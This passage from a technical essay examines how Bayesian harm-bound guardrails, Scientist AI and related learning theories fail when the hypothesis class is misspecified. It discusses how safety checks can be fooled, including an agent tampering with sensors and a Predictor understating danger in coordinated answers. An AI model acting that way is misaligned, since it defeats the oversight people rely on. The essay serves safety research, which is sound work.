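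Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA then stopped investing in specialised AI systems, because general models were improving faster than it had expected, and put the effort into its toolkit instead (ARIA, 2025). The applied work later shifted towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Cybersecurity seems a sensible place to start, since a program's code already supplies much of the world model.

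### Weighing alarm by plausibility

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. A vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. Deferring to the most alarmed member would be safe, but some member will object to almost anything. Their compromise weighs each hypothesis's prediction of harm by its posterior probability:

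$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,h(\tau)$$

Here $D$ is the data so far and $h(\tau)$ is the chance of harm from the proposed action under hypothesis $\tau$. The bound is $h(\tilde\tau)$, the chance of harm under the hypothesis with the largest product.

For example, suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of harm under them is 5%, 20% and 50% respectively. Multiplying each pair gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05. The second product is the largest, so the bound is the second hypothesis's chance of harm, 20%. The posterior average is 14%. If the third hypothesis is true, both figures are too low.

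The guarantee for this product rule is that such errors eventually stop. It assumes independent draws from one fixed law, a countable list of distinct hypotheses, and a positive prior probability for the true one, $\tau^*$. By Doob's theorem, the truth eventually has a higher posterior than any rival. From then on,

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

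The left inequality holds because the truth has the highest posterior, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by the truth's posterior gives $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$, so the bound is at least the true chance of harm. The theorem does not specify when this starts to hold.

### Data that depend on the past

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so they are rarely independent draws. Bengio and colleagues' other guarantee covers any kind of data, but its strength depends on the prior probability of the truth.

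The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability is one plus the total odds of its rivals against it. When the data follow the true hypothesis, this reciprocal is a supermartingale. By the bound used in the worker's case, the probability that the true hypothesis's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is therefore at most $\delta$.

This suggests taking the bound from a shortlist of hypotheses. The check ranks the hypotheses by posterior and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm estimate on the shortlist. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at all times and for every action.

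If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-8}$. Any hypothesis with a posterior of one in a hundred million can then block an action. The designer also has to guess how small the true hypothesis's prior might be, since nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

The shortlist has an advantage when an agent might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one hypothesis predicts the harm that occurs and another predicts the harm that the sensors record. While the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so data cannot separate them. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both will probably stay on the shortlist until the sensors first fail. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the check can block the first attempt.

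### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden pattern determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around that average with variance 1. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible patterns and usually picks arms that it expects to give high rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but it ends early if a single reward exceeds a set limit, which makes the machine explode. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion.

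Over 10,000 episodes, even a check that was given the hidden pattern allowed frequent explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. This 10% threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each together carry a 93% risk of an explosion. To keep the total risk over those 25 actions at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.2%.

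With $\alpha$ near zero, the shortlist check rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few arms and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, it did about as well as a simpler check that used the posterior average. The product rule was about as cautious as the shortlist check with a low $\alpha$, although the rule assumes independent data and the data here were not independent.

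With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. In the experiment, large values of $\alpha$ still gave a high enough bound much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large $\alpha$ usually gave a bound that was too low. The true pattern was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment did not test what happens when the truth is missing.

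### Taking the truth off the list

Bengio and colleagues remark that their concentration result adapts to a list of hypotheses that omits the true one, with the posterior settling on the hypotheses that fit best, as in Berk's theorem. The original result holds for any countable list that includes the truth, but the adapted version can fail when the list is infinite. Grünwald and Langford constructed a learner with an infinite list whose posterior never settles on the unique best fit.

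The harm bound does not carry over even when the list is finite. If the best fit replaces $\tau^*$ in the two inequalities above, they show only that the bound is at least as high as the *best fit's* estimate of harm, not the true chance of harm. The shortlist guarantee also fails, because it requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta$ times the truth's prior, which is now zero, so no positive $\alpha$ is small enough.

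A tie for best fit makes the bound unstable. Suppose the learner that swings between biases of 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin is assessing an action whose chance of harm is 1% under the first bias and 90% under the second. The product rule gives a bound of 1% whenever the odds favour 0.25 by more than 90 to 1, which happens once tails lead heads by five. After 10,000 flips, tails have at least that lead in about 48% of runs. The check would therefore allow the action for long periods and forbid it for others, even though the actual danger stays the same.

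### A rare danger

A unique best fit can be worse, because the check may then settle permanently on a bound that is far too low. In a constructed example, 999 in 1,000 observations are routine. Each routine observation shows whether a harmless event happened, which it does half the time. The other one in 1,000 comes from a dangerous context, where a certain action causes harm 90% of the time. The learner starts with equal probabilities on two hypotheses.

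| | Chance of the routine event | Chance of harm in the dangerous context | KL divergence per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0038 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.0050 |

A's error lowers its log-likelihood by 3.8 nats on average each time the dangerous context comes up, but that happens only once in 1,000 observations. B's error lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats, but on almost every observation. A therefore fits better by 0.0012 nats per observation. After 10,000 observations its lead averages 12 nats, or odds of about 160,000 to 1. The product for A is about 0.01, and the product for B is 0.9 divided by 160,000, or about 0.000006. The rule selects A and gives a bound of 1% for an action that causes harm 90% of the time.

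More data made this check worse. The rule selects A only once the odds in its favour exceed 90 to 1, which takes about 3,750 observations at the average rate. Until then, the bound is usually 90%, which is correct. After 10,000 observations, the result still depends heavily on chance, because only about ten observations come from the dangerous context and each harm moves the log odds 4.5 nats towards B. The standard deviation of the log odds is 17 nats, so the bound is 1% in only about two thirds of runs. After 100,000 observations, it is 1% in 98% of runs.

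In an average run of 10,000 observations, the learner sees nine harms in ten visits to the dangerous context. If A were true, the chance of that many harms would be about one in $10^{17}$. The learner can still be almost certain of A, because Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on all the data together, and routine observations outnumber dangerous ones a thousandfold. A separate tally for the dangerous context would reveal the error, just as separate tallies for each price would have helped the seller.

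The agent's own choices could make it favor B again, but only through more harm. Suppose the agent often enters the dangerous context whenever the check allows the action. Once these visits exceed 0.13% of observations, B fits better and the check starts blocking the action. The agent then receives only routine observations, which gradually restore its belief in A. The seller who considered only two demand lines goes through the same cycle. By the same method, the long-run share of dangerous visits is 0.13%, or about 12 harms per 10,000 observations. The check stays cautious only if accidents keep happening, but a single catastrophe might end the process.

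*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe. Hypothesis A is an example, since it is the more accurate of the two. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more on a world model did not steadily improve the safety of language-model agents, could reduce the number of tasks they completed, and made them much more expensive to run.

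### What the repairs cost

The obvious repair is to broaden the class of hypotheses. Suppose the learner also considers hypothesis C, which gets both numbers right. Even if the prior odds are a million to one in favor of A, the rule will rank C above A after about 2,400 observations on average, only two or three of them from the dangerous context. This works well if the designer knows which details to leave open.

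A designer who doesn't know where the errors are must allow for them everywhere. With 50 independent yes-or-no details and equal prior probability on every combination, the truth's prior is about $10^{-15}$, and 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-17}$. With an $\alpha$ this small, for almost any action the agent could take, some hypothesis on the shortlist may predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, an idea they take from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

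*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent that has a universal prior and hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks to zero over time. It also proves that if an event is simple enough to describe, the agent's own policy never triggers it before a mentor has. These results require a mentor who is always available and does nothing terrible, and nobody yet has a computable version of the agent.

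Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model could exist without being in the check's hypothesis class. A safety check also requires accuracy about everything that could go wrong, while a plan requires it only about the steps it uses.

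The designer could instead reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose this catch-all hypothesis keeps a fixed 1% and implies that every action is certain to cause harm. Its product is always 0.01. An action with a 2% chance of harm under A has a product of 0.0198, which is larger than the catch-all's, so the bound is 2%. An action with a 0.1% chance under A has a product of 0.00099, which is smaller, so the bound comes from the catch-all and is 100%. The check would allow the riskier action and block the safer one. It would also block the dangerous action in the example, but only because the chance of harm under A is so low.

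Averaging removes this reversal, but the catch-all then adds about one percentage point to every estimate. The estimate for the dangerous action would be 2%, which is still far too low. The catch-all must make predictions if its weight is to grow when the other hypotheses predict badly. If those predictions are vague, A will predict the routine data better, and Bayes' rule will reduce the catch-all's weight to almost zero.

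Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar allowance for error. If a world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof that holds in the model holds in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, the rate at which the dangerous context occurs, this bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. We can't get $\varepsilon$ from the learner's posterior, because the learner is nearly certain that A is right.

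More cautious selection only delays the failure. A shortlist with $\alpha=10^{-8}$ keeps B for about 15,000 observations on average, and each further tenfold cut in $\alpha$ adds about 1,900. If the check never dropped a hypothesis, B could protect against this danger forever, but absurd hypotheses could also block every useful action. B must also be on the list from the start, because no way of choosing among the hypotheses will help if they all underestimate the danger.

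Harm-weighted fitting addresses the cause more directly. If each routine observation counts for a tenth of its usual weight, B's divergence falls to 0.0005 and B leads by about 33 nats on average after 10,000 observations. Any weight on routine observations below about 0.76 would eventually favour B. The supermartingale argument still works when weights lie between zero and one and don't depend on the outcome, so the shortlist guarantee would still hold if the truth were in the class. Giving dangerous observations a weight above one would also favour B but could break that guarantee.

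The weighting slows learning from routine data and leaves the learner with a false belief that the routine event happens 55% of the time. The benefit outweighs these drawbacks here, but someone has to know in advance which contexts are dangerous, and a danger that nobody has thought of will get the low weight.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system based on Bayesian caution. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, using a posterior over theories that favours short ones consistent with the data. It could be used to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio gave the motive earlier, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, where he wrote that humanity must avoid "confidently wrong predictions about the harm" that a superintelligent AI's actions could cause.

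In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for this design. They would train a neural network, the Predictor, to match the posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates measured facts from claims people have made, so a user can ask whether a claim is true, not just what people say about it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

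Their worry is that training might still produce a Predictor that steers towards some harmful outcome by understating the danger in many coordinated answers. They prove that

$$\text{chance of a dangerous Predictor}\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues group untrained Predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior, then take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether these two numbers are small. They argue that both are, because dangerous coordination is rare and nothing in training selects for it, but they have no direct way to calculate either number. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small,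 but failing to find them would not confirm it.

The paper assumes that the hypothesis class contains a correct causal model. It justifies this by noting that the class includes programs of any length, each with a positive prior probability, so the prior has a grain of truth if one of them describes the world exactly. The safety theorem does not use this assumption, because it defines danger by the posterior rather than the truth. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log odds of harm too far above what they would be if it gave no answers.

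In the rare-context example, the exact posterior probability of harm is about 1%. A Predictor that reports this figure is honest, and if 1% is an acceptable risk, the theorem does not count the Predictor as dangerous for allowing the action. The paper acknowledges this gap. It treats whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question, and it assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the research, likewise calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says that it does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

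However, a misspecified posterior can make the same mistake repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the leading hypothesis underestimates the effect of one kind of reply, that single error is enough to make the guardrail misjudge every reply of that kind. The argument that hidden scheming is rare gives no reason to think such an error is rare.

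The design also requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight. This differs from harm-weighted fitting because it brings the network's answers on those questions closer to the posterior's, and the posterior's answer would still be 1%. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* says of such a system's high confidence that "we can trust it".

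Such trust is reasonable if the worry is lying, but not if the worry is a wrong hypothesis class, because the learner in the example honestly reports beliefs that it holds confidently but that are wrong.

Bengio has since extended the proposal to systems that act, and he says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can produce an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. An agent would also influence which data it sees, so a later version trained on those data could inherit the earlier one's blind spots. If the earlier version wrongly avoided a safe action, the new data would contain no evidence that the action was safe.

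## An agent too small to contain a model of its world

The safety check in the last section went wrong because its list lacked a correct hypothesis. Adding one fixed it, but some agents cannot be fixed this way. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, gives some prior probability to every computable environment. *Embedded Agency* objects that AIXI has to be far bigger than the world it learns about. AIXI is also uncomputable, so if two copies meet, neither has its true environment, which includes the other copy, on its list.

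Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe the general difficulty in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may lie outside the class, and if Bob uses one that does, Alice's model of him is misspecified. Enlarging the class may not help, because learning to do well against the larger class may require a strategy outside that class too.

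### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to show the harm this can do. The game has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega knows both answers and how the bettor, Bob, would respond to each question, and chooses which one to ask. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A win pays 1.1 and a loss costs 1.

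Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no effect on which answer is right. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob must think that either yes or no has at least a 50% chance of being right. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 by betting on the more likely answer, so he always bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks him one that he gets wrong, so he loses 0.475 per round on average (0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475).

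Playing many rounds doesn't help Bob. Like the approval-seeking chatbot, he assumes that the success rates of his two answers add up to one. But each answer wins 25% of the time, so he keeps switching between them, his estimate stays near 50%, and the next bet always seems to be worth about 0.05. After 1,000 rounds he has lost about 475 and expects to win about 50 in the next 1,000.

The example is less damaging to Bayesians in general than it first appears. Bob would stop betting if his list included the crude hypothesis that he wins 25% of his bets whatever he answers. That hypothesis implies an odd causal structure, in which the right answer seems to depend on the bet, but it predicts the results well and doesn't require simulating Omega. Bob could also choose his answers by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't predict, in which case he would win half his bets and actually earn 0.05 per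 round. The problem is more serious in a world where many things respond to the agent in ways that nobody thought to put on the list.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis doesn't have to predict everything. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own edges) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The agent judges each option by its average payoff under whichever member makes that average lowest, so it doesn't assign probabilities to the members.

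Suppose Ingrid's hypothesis is that all four combinations of answers are equally likely and that Omega may choose the question in any way. Whatever bets she plans, this hypothesis allows for an Omega that asks a question she would get wrong whenever there is one. Betting is therefore worth −0.475 to her and declining is worth 0, so she declines.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a learning guarantee for agents like Ingrid. In each round the agent takes an action $a$, sees an observation $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action. An environment is consistent with $M$ if, after any history and for any action, it draws the observation from some distribution in $M(a)$. It can pick a different one each round and can use the agent's past behaviour against it. The best average reward that the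 agent could secure if it knew $M$ is

$$V_M=\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in M(a)}E_{o\sim\mu}\left[r(a,o)\right].$$

The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is $T\,V_M$ minus its expected total reward. (The coin-flip learners' regret was measured in prediction loss instead.) An agent learns a class if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every hypothesis in the class and every environment consistent with that hypothesis. Its average reward is then at least about $V_M$ in the long run. If several hypotheses are consistent with the environment, this holds even for the one with the highest $V_M$.

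One way to achieve this is to act on the most promising hypothesis that the data have not yet refuted. Suppose Ingrid considers two hypotheses: that at least half of her bets will win, and that anything can happen. Under the first, she expects to earn at least 0.05 per bet, so she starts by betting. Against Omega she wins about 25 of the first 100 bets. If the first hypothesis were true, the chance of so few wins would be below one in a million, so she stops, having lost about 47.5. Her average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. If Omega instead chose questions at random, she would keep betting and earn an average of 0.05 per round. She has to keep testing the first hypothesis as long as she bets, because Omega could behave well for 1,000 rounds and then turn hostile.

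Kosoy and Pathak use the same idea for a much larger class, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the agent's action to the average outcome. Their learner tracks a region of outcomes it has learned to expect. It picks the action with the best worst case within that region and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls inside the region, the learner has earned about as much as it expected over the block. If the average falls clearly outside, the learner enlarges the region. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so enlargements become rare. In the best version of the algorithm, regret grows like $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better on this class. At that rate, a hundred times as many rounds cut the average shortfall roughly tenfold.

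The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true. If the true hypothesis allows behavior that the environment never produces, the data can't reveal that this behavior is allowed, and the learner loses nothing by not knowing. The guarantee is about payoffs, and it doesn't imply that the learner's beliefs converge or that its forecasts are accurate.

### The truth must still fit some hypothesis

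The guarantee applies only if the environment is consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class, which is a weaker form of realizability. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot, whose hypothesis could assign fixed probabilities to how objects move and leave open what people will do. That hypothesis can be true even though nobody could write down an exact model of the people.

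A designer can always meet the condition by including the hypothesis that anything can happen. But this hypothesis guarantees Ingrid a reward of only 0, and it guarantees an agent that can't decline a bet only the worst possible reward. A useful hypothesis has to be true and still specific enough to guarantee a worthwhile reward.

If every hypothesis is false, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose every hypothesis on Ingrid's list implies that at least half of her bets will win. Betting is then worth at least 0.05 under each one, and if she keeps acting on her list, she loses 0.475 per round, as Bob does.

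### The price in caution and computation

An agent that relies on a loose hypothesis forgoes whatever it would have earned by relying on a bolder one. If Ingrid's only hypothesis were that Omega may choose freely, she would always decline to bet, even if Omega chose at random and she could have earned 0.05 per round. She can find out that she is too cautious only by betting, and each trial loses 0.475 on average if Omega is hostile. That loss is acceptable when the bets are small. But the guarantee assumes that the same options come back every round, so it is of little use if one trial could be fatal.

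Revising a credal set also requires care, because applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can make an agent that judges options by their worst case abandon its own plan. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent wins 1 if a randomly drawn ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent is told so and guesses red or black, winning 1 if the guess is right. Before the draw, the agent plans to guess black, because that plan wins with probability two thirds whatever the proportions, while planning to guess red might win with probability only one third. After the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution, the chance of red is at least one third but the chance of black could be zero, so the agent guesses red instead.

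The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by adding what the agent would have won in the case it has just ruled out. If the share of black balls is $b$, guessing red is worth $\tfrac13+(\tfrac23-b)$, which could be as low as one third, and guessing black is worth $b+(\tfrac23-b)=\tfrac23$, so the agent sticks to its plan. However, the added term depends on the agent's payoffs, so an observer can't read the updated state simply as what the agent believes.

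In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which actions have no lasting effects. The agent stores each set by its corner points, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when each set contains a single distribution. In an environment with uncertainty that the agent couldn't reduce to probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a thousand dollars in plain view. It made the best choice, which was to leave the thousand.

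Larger problems may take too much computation to solve. Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in polynomial time when the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. Two other small changes also make the problem NP-hard. In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is hard. Appel and Kosoy cover far more situations, including tasks with several steps, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

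### A class that contains its own users

Another approach is to find a hypothesis class that contains the agents who use it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this question, now known as the grain-of-truth problem, in 1993. They proved that if each Bayesian player in a repeated game gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a Bayesian who is unsure which member of the class it faces.

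*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Consider the class of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who assumes its opponent uses a strategy from this class will end up using one too. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, changes this, because the player's best response is then a strategy outside the enlarged class.

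Their solution for large classes is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above some number $p$, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the program's probability is exactly $p$, which here is 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is an error. The mapmaker whose map the road builders always contradict can't randomize in this way, because a map has to show one definite route.

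The class of programs with access to the same reflective oracle includes every computable strategy and best strategies for Bayesians with priors over the class. Such a Bayesian has a grain of truth even when surrounded by agents like itself, so its predictions merge with the truth for the policy it follows. In the betting game, if Omega had to rely on the same oracle, it could learn the probability of each answer Bob might give, but not which one he would give. In equilibrium, Bob would answer at random and earn his 0.05. The construction does not protect Bob from a more powerful predictor that can foresee his random choices.

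Accurate predictions do not guarantee good payoffs. Leike and colleagues consider two Bayesians playing matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they don't. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each has a prior that makes it nearly certain that changing its policy would bring zero reward forever, so neither changes. Each prior contains a grain of truth, and each player correctly predicts its own rewards.

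Thompson sampling fixes this by making the agents explore. Leike and colleagues prove that, if every agent uses it with this class, the probability that an agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches one. This guarantee covers only payoffs from the present onwards, so an agent that has ruined its prospects while exploring still satisfies it by making the best of what is left.

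*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) fills a gap in the earlier work by proving that ordinary Bayesian players with this class converge to approximate equilibrium in a known repeated game, without the extra exploration. John Nachbar had proved that no class can meet a certain list of natural conditions, one of which is that players learn to predict their opponents. The new class is consistent with his result because it fails a different condition on the list, that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that never takes an action the random one is very unlikely to take.

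In a related framework, agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The paper's convergence result also needs a grain of truth, which again comes from reflective oracles.

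No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can eventually approximate one to any desired accuracy, but nobody can tell when it has reached that accuracy. All the agents must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. Kosoy and Pathak still call the grain-of-truth problem open, since they want a class that is both general and natural. The mathematical problem does seem to be solved, but an observer of real agents cannot check that they share an oracle.

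### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

An agent may also lack the time to work out what its own hypotheses imply. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) study a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow process proves more and more of them. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. A trading strategy exploits the reasoner if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable strategy can exploit it.

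Many guarantees follow from this condition, including that the price of every statement converges. If a statement's price kept moving between below 0.4 and above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.4 and sell it whenever the price was above 0.6. The trader would earn at least 0.2 per cycle without ever putting more than about 0.4 at risk, and so would exploit the reasoner.

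The standard proof of Doob's convergence theorem uses the same trade, but there the trader can't expect a profit under the learner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A logical inductor sets its prices so that the trader can't exploit it on the sequence that actually occurs. It gives every trader a limited budget and searches for prices at which their combined orders make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't require the learner to have a true hypothesis.

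Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a somewhat weak sense. Among the statements in an efficiently generated sequence that are priced at about 70% when they come up, the share that are true keeps returning to about 70%, and if that share converges, it converges to about 70%. If the reasoner learns the answers soon enough, the average error of its prices also goes to zero. Even when a statement asserts that its own price on a given day is below 50%, the price approaches 50%, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from knowing whether it is above or below 50%.

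The theorem guarantees that each belief will settle but puts no limit on how long that takes. No computable limit could hold for every statement, because such a limit would yield a program that separates the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones, and no such program exists. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use.

These guarantees concern beliefs and predictions, and sound reasoning about oneself can still lead to bad decisions. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take five dollars or ten and searches for proofs of what each choice would yield. If it proves that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing, it takes the five. The statement is then true, since anything follows from the false assumption that it takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, a statement that would be true if it were provable is provable. An agent with enough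 time to search therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. A logical inductor doesn't decide this way, but its guarantees don't ensure sensible beliefs about actions it never takes.

### Concern that grows with poor fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, keeps ordinary hypotheses and lets the agent doubt them. The agent values an action under a hypothesis $q$ by looking for the most harmful distribution $p$ that isn't too far from $q$:

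$$\min_p\left\{E_p[u]+\frac1\lambda\,KL(p\,\|\,q)\right\}=-\frac1\lambda\log E_q\left[e^{-\lambda u}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the payoff and $\lambda$ is the agent's concern about misspecification. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the agent maximises its expected payoff, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it considers only the worst case. The agent averages these values over its posterior. Its concern rises when its best hypothesis explains the data much worse than an unrestricted description would, and falls when the hypothesis fits well.

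Bob would do better with such doubts. Under his model he wins half his bets, but he actually wins a quarter, which gives a KL divergence of 0.131 per bet. By the formula, he declines once his concern exceeds about 0.091. Suppose his concern equals the average divergence over all rounds so far, counting rounds in which he declines as zero. He then bets until his concern passes 0.091, declines until it falls below that level, and repeats. In the long run he bets in about 69% of rounds and loses an average of 0.33 per round instead of 0.475. If his concern were ten times the average divergence, he would bet in about 7% of rounds and lose an average of 0.033 per round.

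Lanzani shows that such cycles arise naturally and works out how often the agent takes each action. An agent whose concern grows quickly with unexplained evidence ends up considering only the worst case if its model is wrong, while a very forgiving one comes to maximise expected payoff. These results can be used to predict the agent's behaviour, but they don't ensure that its beliefs become accurate. They also don't guarantee a minimum payoff, as the infra-Bayesian result does.

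The agent's doubts also depend on how poorly its model fits the data it observes. The overconfident worker settles at a level of effort where the model fits perfectly, so the worker's concern would eventually disappear. The safety check that badly underestimated a rare danger did receive evidence against its model, but so rarely that its average divergence was only about a thirtieth of Bob's.
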